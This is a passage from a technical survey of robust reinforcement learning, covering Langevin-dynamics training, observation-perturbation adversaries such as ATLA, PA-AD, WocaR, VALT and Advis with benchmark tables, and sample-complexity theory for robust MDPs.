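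But the effect depends on the amount of noise. At λ = 0.01 the narrow peak is over 2,000 times as likely as the whole plateau, and the largest initial noise in the robot experiments corresponds to λ = 0.0001. A preference for wide regions is therefore a weak explanation at these settings, at least if the sampler has time to converge. Exploration is another possible explanation. A change in the weights alters a policy's actions across many states and carries over into later updates, so it may lead to experience that independent noise in each action would miss. DDPG is known to depend heavily on exploration, and the earlier action-robust work also reported improvements that robustness could not explain. An experiment that adds noise early and then removes it, with equal tuning for all methods, could help distinguish the two explanations.

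Reviewers noticed some of these weaknesses in NeurIPS's published reviews of *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020). One called the method a simple extension of the GAN work and thought the polynomials were marginal to training robust policies. Another found the objective functions too stylised to fit general reinforcement learning. Two asked why there was no comparison with RARL. A reviewer who leaned towards acceptance asked about computation time and said the margin over the baselines seemed smaller with TD3, although TD3's returns were much higher overall. If so, part of the method's advantage with DDPG may have come from correcting DDPG's weaknesses. The most favourable reviewer thought the work solid and incremental, but objected that the method explores weight space, when exploring states matters most in reinforcement learning.

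### Noise in the value function

Later work used the noise in ways that are easier to justify. In *Robust Exploration with Adversary via Langevin Monte Carlo*, Hsu and Pajic (2024) trained both players in a PR-MDP, where the adversary's action replaces the protagonist's with a small probability. The actions are discrete, so neither player needs a policy network. Each player uses a network to estimate the value of every action, then picks the action with the best estimate.

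Hsu and Pajic's method, REAL, adds Langevin noise to the updates of its value networks. The loss is the squared error of the network's predictions on past experience, plus a small penalty on large weights. SGLD then visits many value functions that fit the data about equally well. They agree on actions the player has tried often and differ on actions it has rarely tried, so acting on the current sample leads the player to test the uncertain ones. The distribution describes uncertainty about the values, not a mixed strategy. In practice, REAL uses a variant of SGLD with momentum and adaptive scaling.

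One test was N-Chain, a row of 25, 50 or 75 states. The agent starts next to the left end, where the reward is 0.001 per step. The reward at the right end is 1. An episode lasts nine steps more than the number of states, and the best return is 10. An agent that explores at random almost never reaches the right end, so it learns to collect the smaller reward at the left. The adversary took control with probability 0.01 and tended to move the agent left.

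REAL was generally the best of five exploration methods over ten seeds. Adversarial training improved returns under attack, but the Langevin learner outperformed the others even when trained without an adversary. As in the MuJoCo experiments, much of its advantage was present without adversarial training. The attack was also mild, since even the longest chain has only 84 steps per episode and the adversary acts less than once per episode on average. The tests used the adversary from training, and a policy that does well against its training adversary may fail against another.

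The second test was a computer model of the brain regions involved in Parkinson's disease. The controller chose among 12 frequencies of electrical stimulation, from 15 to 180 hertz, and lost reward for abnormal oscillations and high frequencies. The error was the share of neurons in the thalamus that responded wrongly to their input, and the target was below 0.1. Hsu and Pajic trained against an adversary that took control in a tenth of the steps, and they trained it further once the protagonist had converged, which made the test harder than the one in N-Chain. REAL kept the error around 0.1 and did better than two other exploration methods. Hsu and Pajic also report that REAL coped with random delays in receiving an episode's results if it had trained with such delays.

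They did not compare REAL with MixedNE-LD, which they describe as a method for continuous actions. They also criticise the NR-MDP's assumption that a disturbance acts as a linear blend of two actions. They argue that an intruder who attacks a system through its computer network may take over the controls entirely, which the PR-MDP represents better.

### Sampling the action

Langevin dynamics can also be used to sample the action itself. *Direct Soft-Policy Sampling via Langevin Dynamics* (Ki, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses no policy network. At each step, the agent starts with an arbitrary action and improves it by noisy gradient steps on the critic, so that it chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(wQ(s, a)). A larger w favours the best actions more strongly. Maximum-entropy methods such as SAC aim for this kind of randomised policy, but SAC approximates it with a single bell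 curve, which cannot represent two separate good actions.

The plain version did worse than SAC over nine MuJoCo tasks with five seeds, with a normalised score of 63.4 at the end of training compared with SAC's 71.3. Ki and colleagues attribute this to slow mixing, in which the sampler gets stuck near whichever local peak it finds first. In a two-dimensional test problem with several peaks, raising w hardly changed where the samples ended up.

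To fix this, they train one critic on actions with different amounts of noise added. With a lot of noise, the critic learns an average over a wide neighbourhood, which merges separate peaks into a broad hill. The sampler starts on this smooth version and moves step by step to the sharp one. The score then rose to 95.5, against 83.3 for the best competing method, which generated actions with a diffusion model. Training on Humanoid took 1.65 hours on one graphics card, and the diffusion methods took 1.3 to 5.5 times as long. The weight w still needs tuning by hand.

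These experiments have no adversary and do not change the robot's physics, so they do not test robustness. They are relevant to MixedNE-LD because the plain sampler failed even though it had to search at most 17 dimensions, the number of motors in Humanoid. A Hopper policy with two 64-unit layers has about 5,000 weights, and MixedNE-LD searches these with plain Langevin steps while the opponent keeps changing. If slow mixing is a problem in 17 dimensions, a few noisy steps are unlikely to explore 5,000 dimensions well. The smoothing method could in principle also sample an adversary's pushes, with the sign of Q reversed. This would produce the partly random adversary that QARL aims for, without a second policy network.

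### Does noisy descent-ascent reach the equilibrium?

Mean-field Langevin descent-ascent is an idealised version of the two-player method with infinitely many copies of each player. Each copy follows its noisy gradient against the average of all the opponents, which removes the error that MixedNE-LD introduces by keeping a single vector. If the process converges, it can only converge to one pair of distributions, the mixed equilibrium of a game in which both players also earn a bonus for entropy. Whether it always converges was published as an open problem in 2024.

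Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien (2026), in *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow*, proved that it does not. With the protagonist's parameter θ as the maximiser, their counterexample is

f(θ, ω) = cθω + θ²/2 − θ⁴/12 − ω²/2 + ω⁴/12,

where c sets how strongly the players affect each other. Without the first term, each player has two equally good choices, near 1.7 and −1.7. The first term makes the protagonist want the same sign as the adversary and the adversary want the opposite sign, as in matching pennies. At equilibrium, each player should therefore divide its copies between the two choices.

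Without noise, the pair of parameters moves around a closed loop, which approaches a circle of radius 2 as c grows. According to the theorem, if c is large enough and the noise is small enough, copies that start close together near this loop stay together and keep circling forever. The gradient pulls each player's copies back together faster than the noise spreads them, so they never divide between the two choices.

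In a simulation with 500 copies per player and c = 1.5, a noise scale of 0.5 led to steady oscillation. At about 0.71, the copies spread out and seemed to settle into four clusters, one for each combination of choices. More noise thus helps convergence, but to the equilibrium of a game with a larger bonus for randomness, which is further from the original game.

Several positive results are compatible with this failure. *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system* (2026) proves that distributions that start near the equilibrium approach it exponentially fast, whereas the counterexample starts far from the equilibrium. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien also cite proofs of convergence from any start when one player moves on a much faster timescale than the other. This is the continuous counterpart of retraining the adversary after every small step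 of the protagonist, and in a simulator it also requires a lot of computation per protagonist update.

Averaging past gradients can also secure convergence. In *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2025), each player follows an average of its own past gradients in which older ones count for less, and the distributions converge exponentially fast to the mixed equilibrium for a fixed entropy bonus. The original mirror descent scheme for GANs also used the opponent's whole history. MixedNE-LD dropped that history to save computation and instead averages each player's own weights over a step or two, so this guarantee does not extend to it.

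## Adversaries that alter observations, and cheaper inner searches, from 2020

The adversaries described so far change what happens to the robot, by pushing it, altering its physics or taking over its motors. An adversary can also change only what the policy observes. A car's GPS reading, for example, can be wrong by several metres without the car having moved. These errors are harder to train against than pushes, because the policy no longer receives the true state. Work on them has produced several ways to approximate the inner problem without simulating an adversary.

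### A true state and a false reading

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defined the state-adversarial MDP. (This is a different Zhang from the one who studied linear games.) At each step, the adversary picks an observation ŝ from a set B(s) around the true state s, and the policy picks an action as if ŝ were the state. The reward and next state depend on that action and on s. In robot tasks, B(s) usually contains every observation that differs from s by at most ε in each component.

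For a fixed policy π, the worst-case value satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) Q(s, a),

where the sum runs over actions and Q(s, a) is the expected reward for a in the true state s, plus γ times the worst-case value of the next state. As in a rectangular robust MDP, the inner problem is therefore an ordinary MDP for the adversary, whose action here is the observation it displays. A false reading that does little harm now may put the robot off balance and make a fall possible ten steps later, so the adversary has to plan ahead. Finding the best attack is therefore a reinforcement learning problem.

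Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, used PPO to approximate the optimal adversary. Their adversary network sees the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the trainer clips to the permitted size. Training the adversary requires running the agent but not inspecting its weights. Without an attack, ordinary PPO policies earned returns of 5687 on Ant and 7117 on HalfCheetah. The strongest earlier attack reduced these to small positive returns, while the learned adversary made the robots run backwards and reduced the returns to −872 and −660.

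### Why one policy may not be best everywhere

Unlike an ordinary MDP, a state-adversarial MDP may have no single policy that is best from every starting state, if the policy can use only the current observation. Suppose there are two states, X and Y, and the adversary can display either one in both. The agent acts once. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 in X and 0 in Y, and action 2 does the reverse. Always taking action 1 is best from X and worst from Y, and always taking action 2 is the opposite. Choosing by coin toss gives an expected reward of 0.5 from either state. No policy is best from both, because the agent would have to act differently in states that the adversary can make look the same.

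Memory can help, since an agent that knows where it has been can often tell that a reading is false. Zhang and colleagues show this in a small grid with a target and several traps, where the adversary can shift the observed position by one cell. The policy is stored in a table, so the attack does not exploit a neural network. Under attack, the ordinary optimal policy repeatedly walks into a trap. A policy with eight internal memory states, computed against the same fixed adversary, reaches the target with nearly the full reward.

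With the adversary fixed, the agent's task is a partially observable MDP, rather than the ordinary MDP that results in RARL. The best action therefore generally depends on the history of observations and actions. Exact solvers for partially observable problems work only on small examples, so Zhang and colleagues gave their robot policies an LSTM, a neural network that carries information from one step to the next.

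### Penalising sensitive policies

The cheapest defence does not look for the worst attack at all. If the policy responds almost identically to every observation in B(s), the adversary has little to gain. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* makes this precise with a bound:

largest loss of value ≤ C · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)).

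D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. C does not depend on the policy.

The bound is very loose. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a standard calculation gives C = R/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 this is 10,000R, while no return can exceed 100R, so the bound is useless once a false reading can shift 1 per cent of the action probability. For a Gaussian policy that controls one motor, shifting the mean by 2.5 per cent of a standard deviation is enough.

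In practice, the trainer adds a penalty to the PPO loss for the largest change that a perturbation can cause. For a bell-curve policy with mean μ(s) and standard deviations σᵢ, the penalty in state s is

max over ŝ in B(s) of ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ².

This is still an inner problem, but it involves only one state at a time and needs no simulation. One way to solve it is convex relaxation, which passes the whole set B(s) through the network and returns bounds on the outputs. Another is gradient ascent on ŝ. The gradient is zero at the starting point ŝ = s, where the penalty has its minimum, so the search uses Langevin noise to move away from that point.

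*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports that the original code made this noise too small. Training starts with tiny perturbations and gradually enlarges them, and in the early stages the error kept the search near ŝ = s. Most later codebases were built on the original code and inherited the error. Andam and colleagues also found that one step of power iteration gave a better estimate than ten steps of Langevin search.

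The penalty ignores what happens after the current step. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two bridges over a valley, one short and narrow, the other long and wide. The wide bridge is the better choice in fog, but a policy can respond smoothly to its observations and still take the narrow one. Increasing the penalty does not solve this. On Hopper, no penalty weight made the smooth policy as robust as the policies Zhang and colleagues trained against a learned adversary, and the largest weight cut its return without disturbances to 1436.

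### Alternating with a learned observer of weaknesses

Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) puts the learned attack into the training loop. It alternates PPO updates of the agent and the adversary, as RARL does, with one update each per round. The agent trains on the perturbed observations because training it on the true states gave worse results.

Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents per method and reported the one with median robustness. They attacked each reported agent in six ways, with hundreds of adversaries in total. The table gives the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return under any attack.

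| Task | PPO | Smoothness penalty | ATLA | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 / 636 | 3705 / 1076 | 2559 / 976 | 3487 / 1224 | 3291 / 1772 |
| Walker2d | 4472 / 1086 | 4487 / 2908 | 3138 / 2213 | 3920 / 3219 | 3842 / 3239 |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 / −660 | 3632 / 3028 | 5417 / 2170 | 5766 / 2485 | 6157 / 4806 |
| Ant | 5687 / −872 | 4292 / 2511 | 4894 / 33 | 5612 / 716 | 5359 / 3765 |

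Zhang and colleagues write that ATLA without memory beats the smoothness penalty on Hopper and Walker2d, but in their results the penalty scores higher on all four tasks. With memory, ATLA is slightly ahead on Hopper and Walker2d, by much less than the spread between episodes. Combining both methods gives clearly the best scores on HalfCheetah and Ant. The two methods evidently correct different faults, as Zhang and colleagues argue: the penalty makes the network less sensitive, while training against the adversary leads the policy to avoid situations where a false reading would do serious harm. Memory alone does not help, since PPO with an LSTM scored −886 on HalfCheetah and −513 on Ant under attack.

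The learned attack was not always the strongest of the six. Against ATLA with memory on Walker2d, it lowered the return to 3463, while an older attack based on a learned value function lowered it to 3219. Since the learned adversary missed a stronger attack, the true worst-case return may be lower than any in the table.

ATLA trained for 5 million steps on the first three tasks, while PPO and the penalty method trained for 2 million. On Ant, all methods trained for 10 million. Training PPO for longer did not make it more robust to strong attacks, so the extra steps do not explain ATLA's gain over PPO. In their own runs, Nakanishi and colleagues report training ATLA for 10 million steps on the first three tasks and 20 million on Ant, twice as many as for PPO.

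### Choosing a direction in action space

Ant's observation has 111 components, so ATLA's adversary has to learn a 111-dimensional action, although the robot has only eight motors. In PA-AD, a method from 2022, the adversary instead learns to choose a target action for the agent, which has eight components on Ant. A gradient calculation then searches B(s) for the observation that moves the agent's output closest to that target. Only the choice of target needs reinforcement learning, but the gradient calculation requires access to the agent's weights.

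In the runs by Nakanishi and colleagues, alternating training with this adversary gave a worst score of 2700 on Ant, compared with 2408 for ATLA. It did worse than ATLA on the other three tasks, whose observations have 11 to 17 components. These results are consistent with the method helping mainly when observations are large, though the gap on Ant is small.

PA-AD needs as many environment steps as ATLA but more computation, because it calculates a gradient at every simulated step. Andam and colleagues found that, on HalfCheetah, PA-AD took nearly four times as long as ATLA to collect data and about 1.8 times as long to train overall.

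### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

WocaR, also from 2022, trains an extra critic where ATLA trains an adversary. Convex relaxation gives the range of actions into which a false reading could push the policy in each state. The critic then learns from ordinary trajectories to predict

r + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_worst(s′, a′),

where A(s′) is that range in the next state s′. Fifty gradient steps on the critic look for the minimum. Nie and colleagues later trained a similar pessimistic critic against disturbed actions, with a fixed limit on the disturbance. In WocaR the limit depends on the policy, so a policy that is less sensitive to its observations faces a weaker adversary.

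Training then favours actions with a high worst-case value. It also weights the smoothness penalty in each state by the ordinary value minus the lowest worst-case value of any action there. A robot at the edge of a drop is therefore penalised more for inconsistent actions than one on open ground.

If the critic were exact and the range contained every action that an attack could cause, the critic's value would be a lower bound on the true worst case. That bound might be too low, because the range can include combinations of motor commands that no single observation produces. But the trained critic is an approximation, and its gradient search can miss the minimum. Andam and colleagues also found that the original code computed the range for perturbations of 0.01 on every task. The usual attacks are 5 to 15 times larger. The code also left out the state weights.

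The method saves much simulation but gives erratic results. Nakanishi and colleagues trained it for 2 million steps on Walker2d and got a worst score of 3791, well above ATLA's 2359. It scored −637 on Ant after 10 million steps. Andam and colleagues, using their own implementation and many more attackers, got only 185 on Walker2d.

### A virtual adversary

ATLA cannot simply reuse old experience to train its adversary, because the agent has changed since. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid this problem with virtual alternative training (VALT), an off-policy method built on SAC. It relies on the fact that a false observation affects the world only through the action that follows. For a fixed policy, the adversary's value for displaying ŝ in state s is therefore

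Q_adv(s, ŝ) = −Σ π(a | ŝ) Q(s, a).

The trainer can evaluate any false observation by passing it through the current policy to get action probabilities, then combining these with Q(s, a) from the agent's existing critic. This requires no second critic or attacked trajectories. Nakanishi and colleagues prove that the Bellman updates for the two players converge at rate γ to values that are equal and opposite. This symmetry holds only if the critic's training target includes a worst-case adversary at later steps.

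Their adversary is softened, much like QARL's. It chooses ŝ within the permitted range with probability proportional to exp(−V(s, ŝ)/T). Here V(s, ŝ) is the agent's expected value after seeing ŝ, including SAC's bonus for varied actions, and T is a temperature. VALT-SOFT trains a network on stored states to imitate this distribution. VALT-EPS instead uses gradient search to find the worst observation, gives it a fixed share of the probability and spreads the rest evenly over the range.

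The table lists environment steps in millions and then the lowest average return under any of eight attacks, for the run with the median seed. Every robust method except SAC with the smoothness penalty trains against an adversary, and most of them also use the penalty.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA | 10 / 3504 | 10 / 1806 | 10 / 2359 | 20 / 2408 |
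| SAC | 1 / −51 | 0.5 / 2979 | 1.5 / 337 | 3 / −1953 |
| SAC with smoothness penalty | 1 / 2026 | 0.5 / 2947 | 1.5 / 5180 | 3 / 68 |
| SAC with a simulated PPO adversary | 6 / 1823 | 5.5 / 3198 | 6.5 / 1343 | 13 / −354 |
| VALT-EPS | 1 / 4647 | 0.5 / 3212 | 1.5 / 3442 | 3 / 1487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 1 / 3584 | 0.5 / 2986 | 1.5 / 4981 | 3 / 2757 |

VALT used between a twentieth and a seventh of ATLA's steps, but part of that saving comes from SAC, which learns from less data than PPO. The fairer comparison is with the simulated adversary, which added 5 million steps on three tasks and 10 million on Ant, while VALT adds none. Both versions of VALT did better than the simulated adversary on every task except Hopper, where VALT-SOFT was slightly behind. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that the softened problem is easier to solve than the original, in which the two players have to stay in balance.

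On Hopper, plain SAC already scored 2979, more than any of the PPO methods, so it is hard to judge robust training from those results. On Walker2d, the smoothness penalty alone beat both versions of VALT. On Ant, PPO with the penalty scored 3196, more than VALT-SOFT, but it trained for 10 million steps, over three times as many. VALT's main advantage is therefore sample efficiency, and it clearly improved robustness only on HalfCheetah.

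The stored states were also collected under milder disturbances than the critic assumes. VALT-EPS collects data with random observation errors because a gradient search at every step would take too long. About half of the data generally came from undisturbed observations. On Ant, collecting all the data under attack made VALT-SOFT so pessimistic that training failed. Nakanishi and colleagues regard the mismatch between the collected data and the critic's assumption as an open problem.

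### Reweighting trajectories that already exist

Andam and colleagues' adversarial importance sampling (Advis) is also meant to protect a policy against small errors in its observations. It takes the trajectories that PPO has collected without any attack and estimates what the average return would have been if an adversary had changed the action probabilities. It does not alter observations during training, and it trains neither an adversary nor an extra critic.

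Take a robot with one motor, whose policy in some state has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Suppose convex relaxation shows that a false reading can move the mean anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The robot took the action 0.3, which turned out better than average. An adversary would want to make this action rarer, so Advis moves the mean as far from it as possible, to −0.1, and the action becomes 0.87 times as likely. If the robot had taken the action 0.5 and it had turned out badly, Advis would move the mean towards it, to 0.1, which makes it 1.20 times as likely. The weight of a trajectory is the product of these ratios:

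ρ = Πₜ π_wc(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ),

where π_old is the policy that collected the data and π_wc gives the adjusted probabilities. The weighted average of the returns is the estimate of the worst case. PPO then optimises its usual objective plus a term that raises this estimate or reduces its distance from the ordinary return. An older method, Radial, uses the same adjusted probabilities one step at a time, without multiplying them along the trajectory.

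Long products are unstable; a hundred good actions like the one above would give a trajectory a weight below one millionth. Andam and colleagues therefore enlarge the perturbations gradually, compute the weights over short windows and divide each weight by their sum. The short windows keep the estimate stable but limit how far ahead it can account for an attack.

They describe their estimates as unbiased or consistent for the worst case, which is too strong. The rule adjusts each action separately, so the new probabilities need not add up to 1. If the middle half of the actions in the example are good and the rest bad, the probabilities add up to about 1.1. No single false reading could produce such a policy. The rule also judges actions by how good they are without an attack, so it can overlook an action that becomes dangerous only if the attack continues.

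Reweighting also cannot create new experience. If the weights add up to 1, the estimate is an average of recorded returns and cannot be lower than the lowest of them. A fall absent from the data does not affect the estimate, whereas ATLA's adversary can cause one. CVaR training has the same limitation.

In the main experiment, every method used 2 million steps, three seeds and a network without memory. Andam and colleagues attacked each agent with 2,328 learned adversaries, because settings that produce a strong attack on one method often fail against another. The table gives the return without an attack and the lowest return under any of these attacks.

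| Task | Smoothness penalty | Radial | ATLA | PA-AD | WocaR | Advis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4903 / 3796 | 4054 / 4028 | 5401 / 343 | 4294 / 1934 | 5666 / −89 | 4781 / 4111 |
| Hopper | 3555 / 1129 | 3487 / 859 | 3261 / 869 | 3106 / 615 | 3317 / 596 | 2600 / 1569 |
| Walker2d | 6129 / 401 | 3114 / 543 | 6132 / 222 | 5781 / 1624 | 6403 / 185 | 4627 / 2155 |

Advis has the highest worst-case score on each task, but its lead over Radial on HalfCheetah is negligible, and its undisturbed return on Hopper is the lowest of any method. Each worst-case score also depends on a single attacker out of thousands. On Walker2d, the smoothness penalty does better than Advis when the average covers more than the worst 2 per cent of attackers. The comparison puts ATLA at a disadvantage, because its original tests used 5 million steps and it did best there with memory and the smoothness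 penalty, neither of which it had here.

### What each method spends on the inner problem

The figures below are total training times on HalfCheetah relative to plain PPO, calculated from Andam and colleagues' measurements. The Advis figure is for a batch size close to that of the other methods.

| Method | Extra environment steps | Gradient computation | Bound on the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
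| Smoothness penalty | None | Output limits or a short search in each state; 1.9 times PPO | Yes, but too loose to be useful |
| ATLA | About as many as the agent uses | Training a second policy; 2.1 times PPO | None |
| PA-AD | About as many as the agent uses | Training a smaller second policy, plus a gradient at every simulated step; 3.9 times PPO | None |
| WocaR | None | An extra critic and up to 50 search steps per state; 2.1 times PPO | A lower bound if the critic and action range are exact; none in practice |
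| VALT | None | An adversary network trained on stored states, or a gradient search | None for the trained policy; exact updates converge for a softened adversary |
| Advis | None | Output limits and reweighting; 1.4 times PPO | None |

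## How many samples robustness costs: theory from 2022

The training requirements reported so far apply to particular robots and code. Theorists ask more generally how many samples any algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal robust policy, and whether that is more than ordinary reinforcement learning needs. Most of their answers concern problems small enough to store in a table. In such problems, protecting against faulty actions takes no extra samples. Protecting against errors in the transition model can take fewer samples than ordinary learning, take many more, or be impossible, depending on the uncertainty set and where the data come from.

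### Three sources of data

Let the problem have S states and A actions. An episode lasts H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. In problems without a fixed end, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) replaces H (100 steps at γ = 0.99). The data come from the nominal model, usually the simulator, and the uncertainty set surrounds that model.

A learner is best off with a generative model, which samples a next state for any state and action the learner chooses. In offline learning, the learner has only a fixed data set. In online learning, it plays whole episodes in the nominal environment and sees only the states it reaches.

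Sample complexity is the number of samples (or episodes, online) that the learner needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose worst-case return is within ε of the best possible. Regret instead adds up the shortfalls during learning:

Regret(K) = Σₖ (V* − V(πₖ)),

where V(πₖ) is the worst-case return of the policy used in episode k and V* is the best worst-case return. If regret grows as c√K, the average shortfall is c/√K. A policy drawn at random from the K policies is then within ε on average once K reaches c²/ε².

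An algorithm is minimax optimal if no other needs fewer samples on the hardest problem of a given size. Theorists prove this by showing that an upper bound for the algorithm matches a lower bound for all algorithms. The comparison ignores constants and logarithms, as do all the bounds below. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs about SAH³/ε² episodes online, or SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples from a generative model.

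### Faulty actions cost nothing extra

Liu and colleagues studied the PR-MDP, in which the adversary's action replaces the agent's with a known probability α. Episodes have a fixed length, so each step has its own values, but the Bellman equation keeps its form, with weight 1 − α on the highest Q value and α on the lowest. Their algorithm, ARRLC (action robust reinforcement learning with certificates), has to estimate these Q values from experience, so it keeps an upper bound U and a lower bound L on each. At first, U is the most reward that could still follow and L is 0. Each episode then works as follows:

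1. In each state, the agent picks the action with the highest U and the adversary picks the action with the lowest L. The simulator executes the agent's action with probability 1 − α and the adversary's with probability α.
2. The learner updates its average rewards and transition frequencies.
3. Working back from the last step, it sets U to the average reward plus the average upper value of the next state plus a bonus. It sets L in the same way from the lower values, but subtracts the bonus.
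4. It picks new actions a and b for each state. The state's upper value is (1 − α)U(s, a) + αU(s, b), and its lower value is the same expression with L.

The bonus shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times the learner has tried the action. An untried action has the highest possible U and the lowest possible L, so both players have a reason to test it. U remains a valid upper bound even if b is not the adversary's best action, because a weaker adversary can only leave the agent with more reward. L remains a valid lower bound because b minimises L.

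The two values at the start state form a certificate. If they are 62 and 65, then with high probability the current policy guarantees a return of at least 62 and no policy guarantees more than 65. ARRLC outputs the policy for which these two values are closest. The certificate assumes that α is right and that nothing else about the environment changes.

Liu and colleagues proved that ARRLC needs of the order of

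SAH³/ε² + S²AH³/ε

episodes, and that its regret is of the order of √(SAH³K) + S²AH³. Once ε falls below 1/S, the first term of the sample bound dominates, and this term is the ordinary cost.

Robustness adds little to the number of samples needed, partly because the environment executes only one action per step. The learner therefore estimates one transition distribution per state and action, as in ordinary learning. In a general two-player game, the next state depends on both players' actions, which gives A times as many distributions, so Nash-VI, a general game algorithm, needs A times as many episodes as ARRLC. V-learning, another such algorithm, needs H² times as many episodes as ARRLC. The learner can also produce the worst case itself by executing the adversary's actions during training, so its data include the states they lead to.

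The claim of optimality rests on the case α = 0, where the problem is an ordinary MDP and the lower bound for MDPs applies. That bound does not establish how many samples are needed for a particular α above 0. At α = 1, for example, the agent never has control, so all policies are equally good and no samples are needed.

A second version of the algorithm stores values but no transition model. Its bound is SAH⁵/ε², which is 10,000 times larger at H = 100. Because this version updates only the entries it visits, it changes its policy in a state only if the new policy improves the lower bound.

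The experiments used a cliff-walking grid of 4 by 12 cells and an inverted pendulum, with α = 0.2 in training. In testing, a random action or a fixed harmful one, such as a step towards the cliff, sometimes replaced the agent's choice. ARRLC generally earned much more reward than ORLC, a similar algorithm without the adversary. It also converged faster than the robust temporal-difference method of Klima and colleagues, which has no bound on its sample complexity. These tests are mild because neither kind of replacement adapts to the policy. The theory also doesn't cover the pendulum's continuous states.

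### The shape of the uncertainty set

When the transition probabilities are uncertain, the number of samples needed for robustness depends on how the designer measures the distance between models. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares two distances in the setting of rectangular uncertainty sets and a generative model. Its method draws the same number of next states for every state and action, uses the observed frequencies as the nominal model, and runs robust value iteration on the uncertainty set around that model.

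In a total variation set of radius σ, the worst model moves probability σ from the best next states to the worst state. If the next states have values of 10, 6 and 0 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their average is 6.8, and at σ = 0.1 the worst case is 5.8. The number of samples needed is of the order of

SA / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × min( 1/(1 − γ), 1/σ ),

and Shi and colleagues proved a matching lower bound. Robust learning therefore never needs more samples than ordinary learning here, apart from constants and logarithms. At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, it needs a tenth as many.

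This saving comes from the adversary's strength. If it can send the agent to the worst state with probability σ at every step, no state can be much better than the worst. In the example, values can differ by at most about 10, compared with 100 in an ordinary problem, so the estimates are less noisy. But the smaller range also makes a fixed ε easier to reach. For an error of 1 per cent of the largest possible difference, the ordinary learner needs ε = 1 and the robust one needs ε = 0.1. By that standard, the robust learner needs ten times as many samples.

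The chi-squared distance from the nominal distribution q to p is

Σ q(s′) · ( p(s′)/q(s′) − 1 )².

For this set, Shi and colleagues proved that SA(1 + σ)/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples are enough. When σ is about 1, a lower bound of the same order shows that robustness multiplies the number of samples needed by 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. For very large sets, with σ above about 1/(1 − γ)³, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to σ. Between these cases, the upper and lower bounds still don't match.

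Rare events probably explain much of the difference. Suppose a fall has a nominal probability of 0.0001. A chi-squared set with σ = 1 lets the adversary raise it to 0.0101, but if the nominal probability is really 0.0002, the adversary can raise it to 0.0143, so the learner has to estimate the probability of a very rare event accurately. With a total variation set with σ = 0.1, the limits are 0.1001 and 0.1002, so the same estimation error hardly changes what the adversary can do.

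Sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence resisted analysis for longer. Early bounds contained the factor exp(1/(1 − γ)), which is about 10⁴³ at γ = 0.99. Later ones replaced it with a power of 1/p, where p is the smallest nonzero transition probability. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, reduced the cost further. For σ below 1, their upper bound is the ordinary number of samples multiplied by

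1 + min( exp(σ/p), √σ/p ) + √σ/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, p = 0.001 and σ = 0.25, this factor is 551, compared with 100,000 under the best earlier bound. If σ is smaller than both p and (1 − γ)², robustness does not increase the order of the number of samples needed.

Once σ reaches log(1/p), which is 6.9 for p = 0.001, the adversary can make any possible transition certain, so the learner only needs to know which transitions are possible. Wang and colleagues show that learning this takes about SA/p samples, however small ε is. For intermediate σ, their upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of up to 1/(1 − γ) or (1 − γ)/p, whichever is larger.

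*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends minimax-optimal bounds for total variation sets to the long-run average reward. Its analysis also assumes a generative model and leaves online learning, the natural next step, to future work.

For fixed data sets, Shi and colleagues replace SA in their upper bounds with 1/μ, where μ is the smallest share of the data that any state-action pair receives. With 1,000 pairs, the bound stays the same if all have equal shares, but is a thousand times larger if one has only a millionth of the data.

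### States that training never visits

An online learner can fail no matter how many episodes it plays. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves this with an example that has two states and three steps. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad state gives 0. The agent starts in the good state, and in the nominal environment it stays there. In the bad state, one of two actions leads back to the good state more often, but the agent doesn't know which.

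With a total variation set, the worst-case model can move the agent from the good state to the bad one with probability σ. The robust policy must therefore choose the better action in the bad state, but the learner can't find out which action that is because no episode in the nominal environment reaches that state. Suppose σ = 0.1 and the two actions succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. The wrong choice then lowers the worst-case return by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The learner can do no better than choose at random, which loses 0.03 per episode on average, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes K.

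Making the bad state barely reachable does not help much. If the nominal environment leads there with probability 2⁻ᴴ, the learner still needs exponentially many episodes to learn about it. A generative model removes this difficulty because the learner can sample transitions from the bad state directly, as does a simulator that can start an episode from any state.

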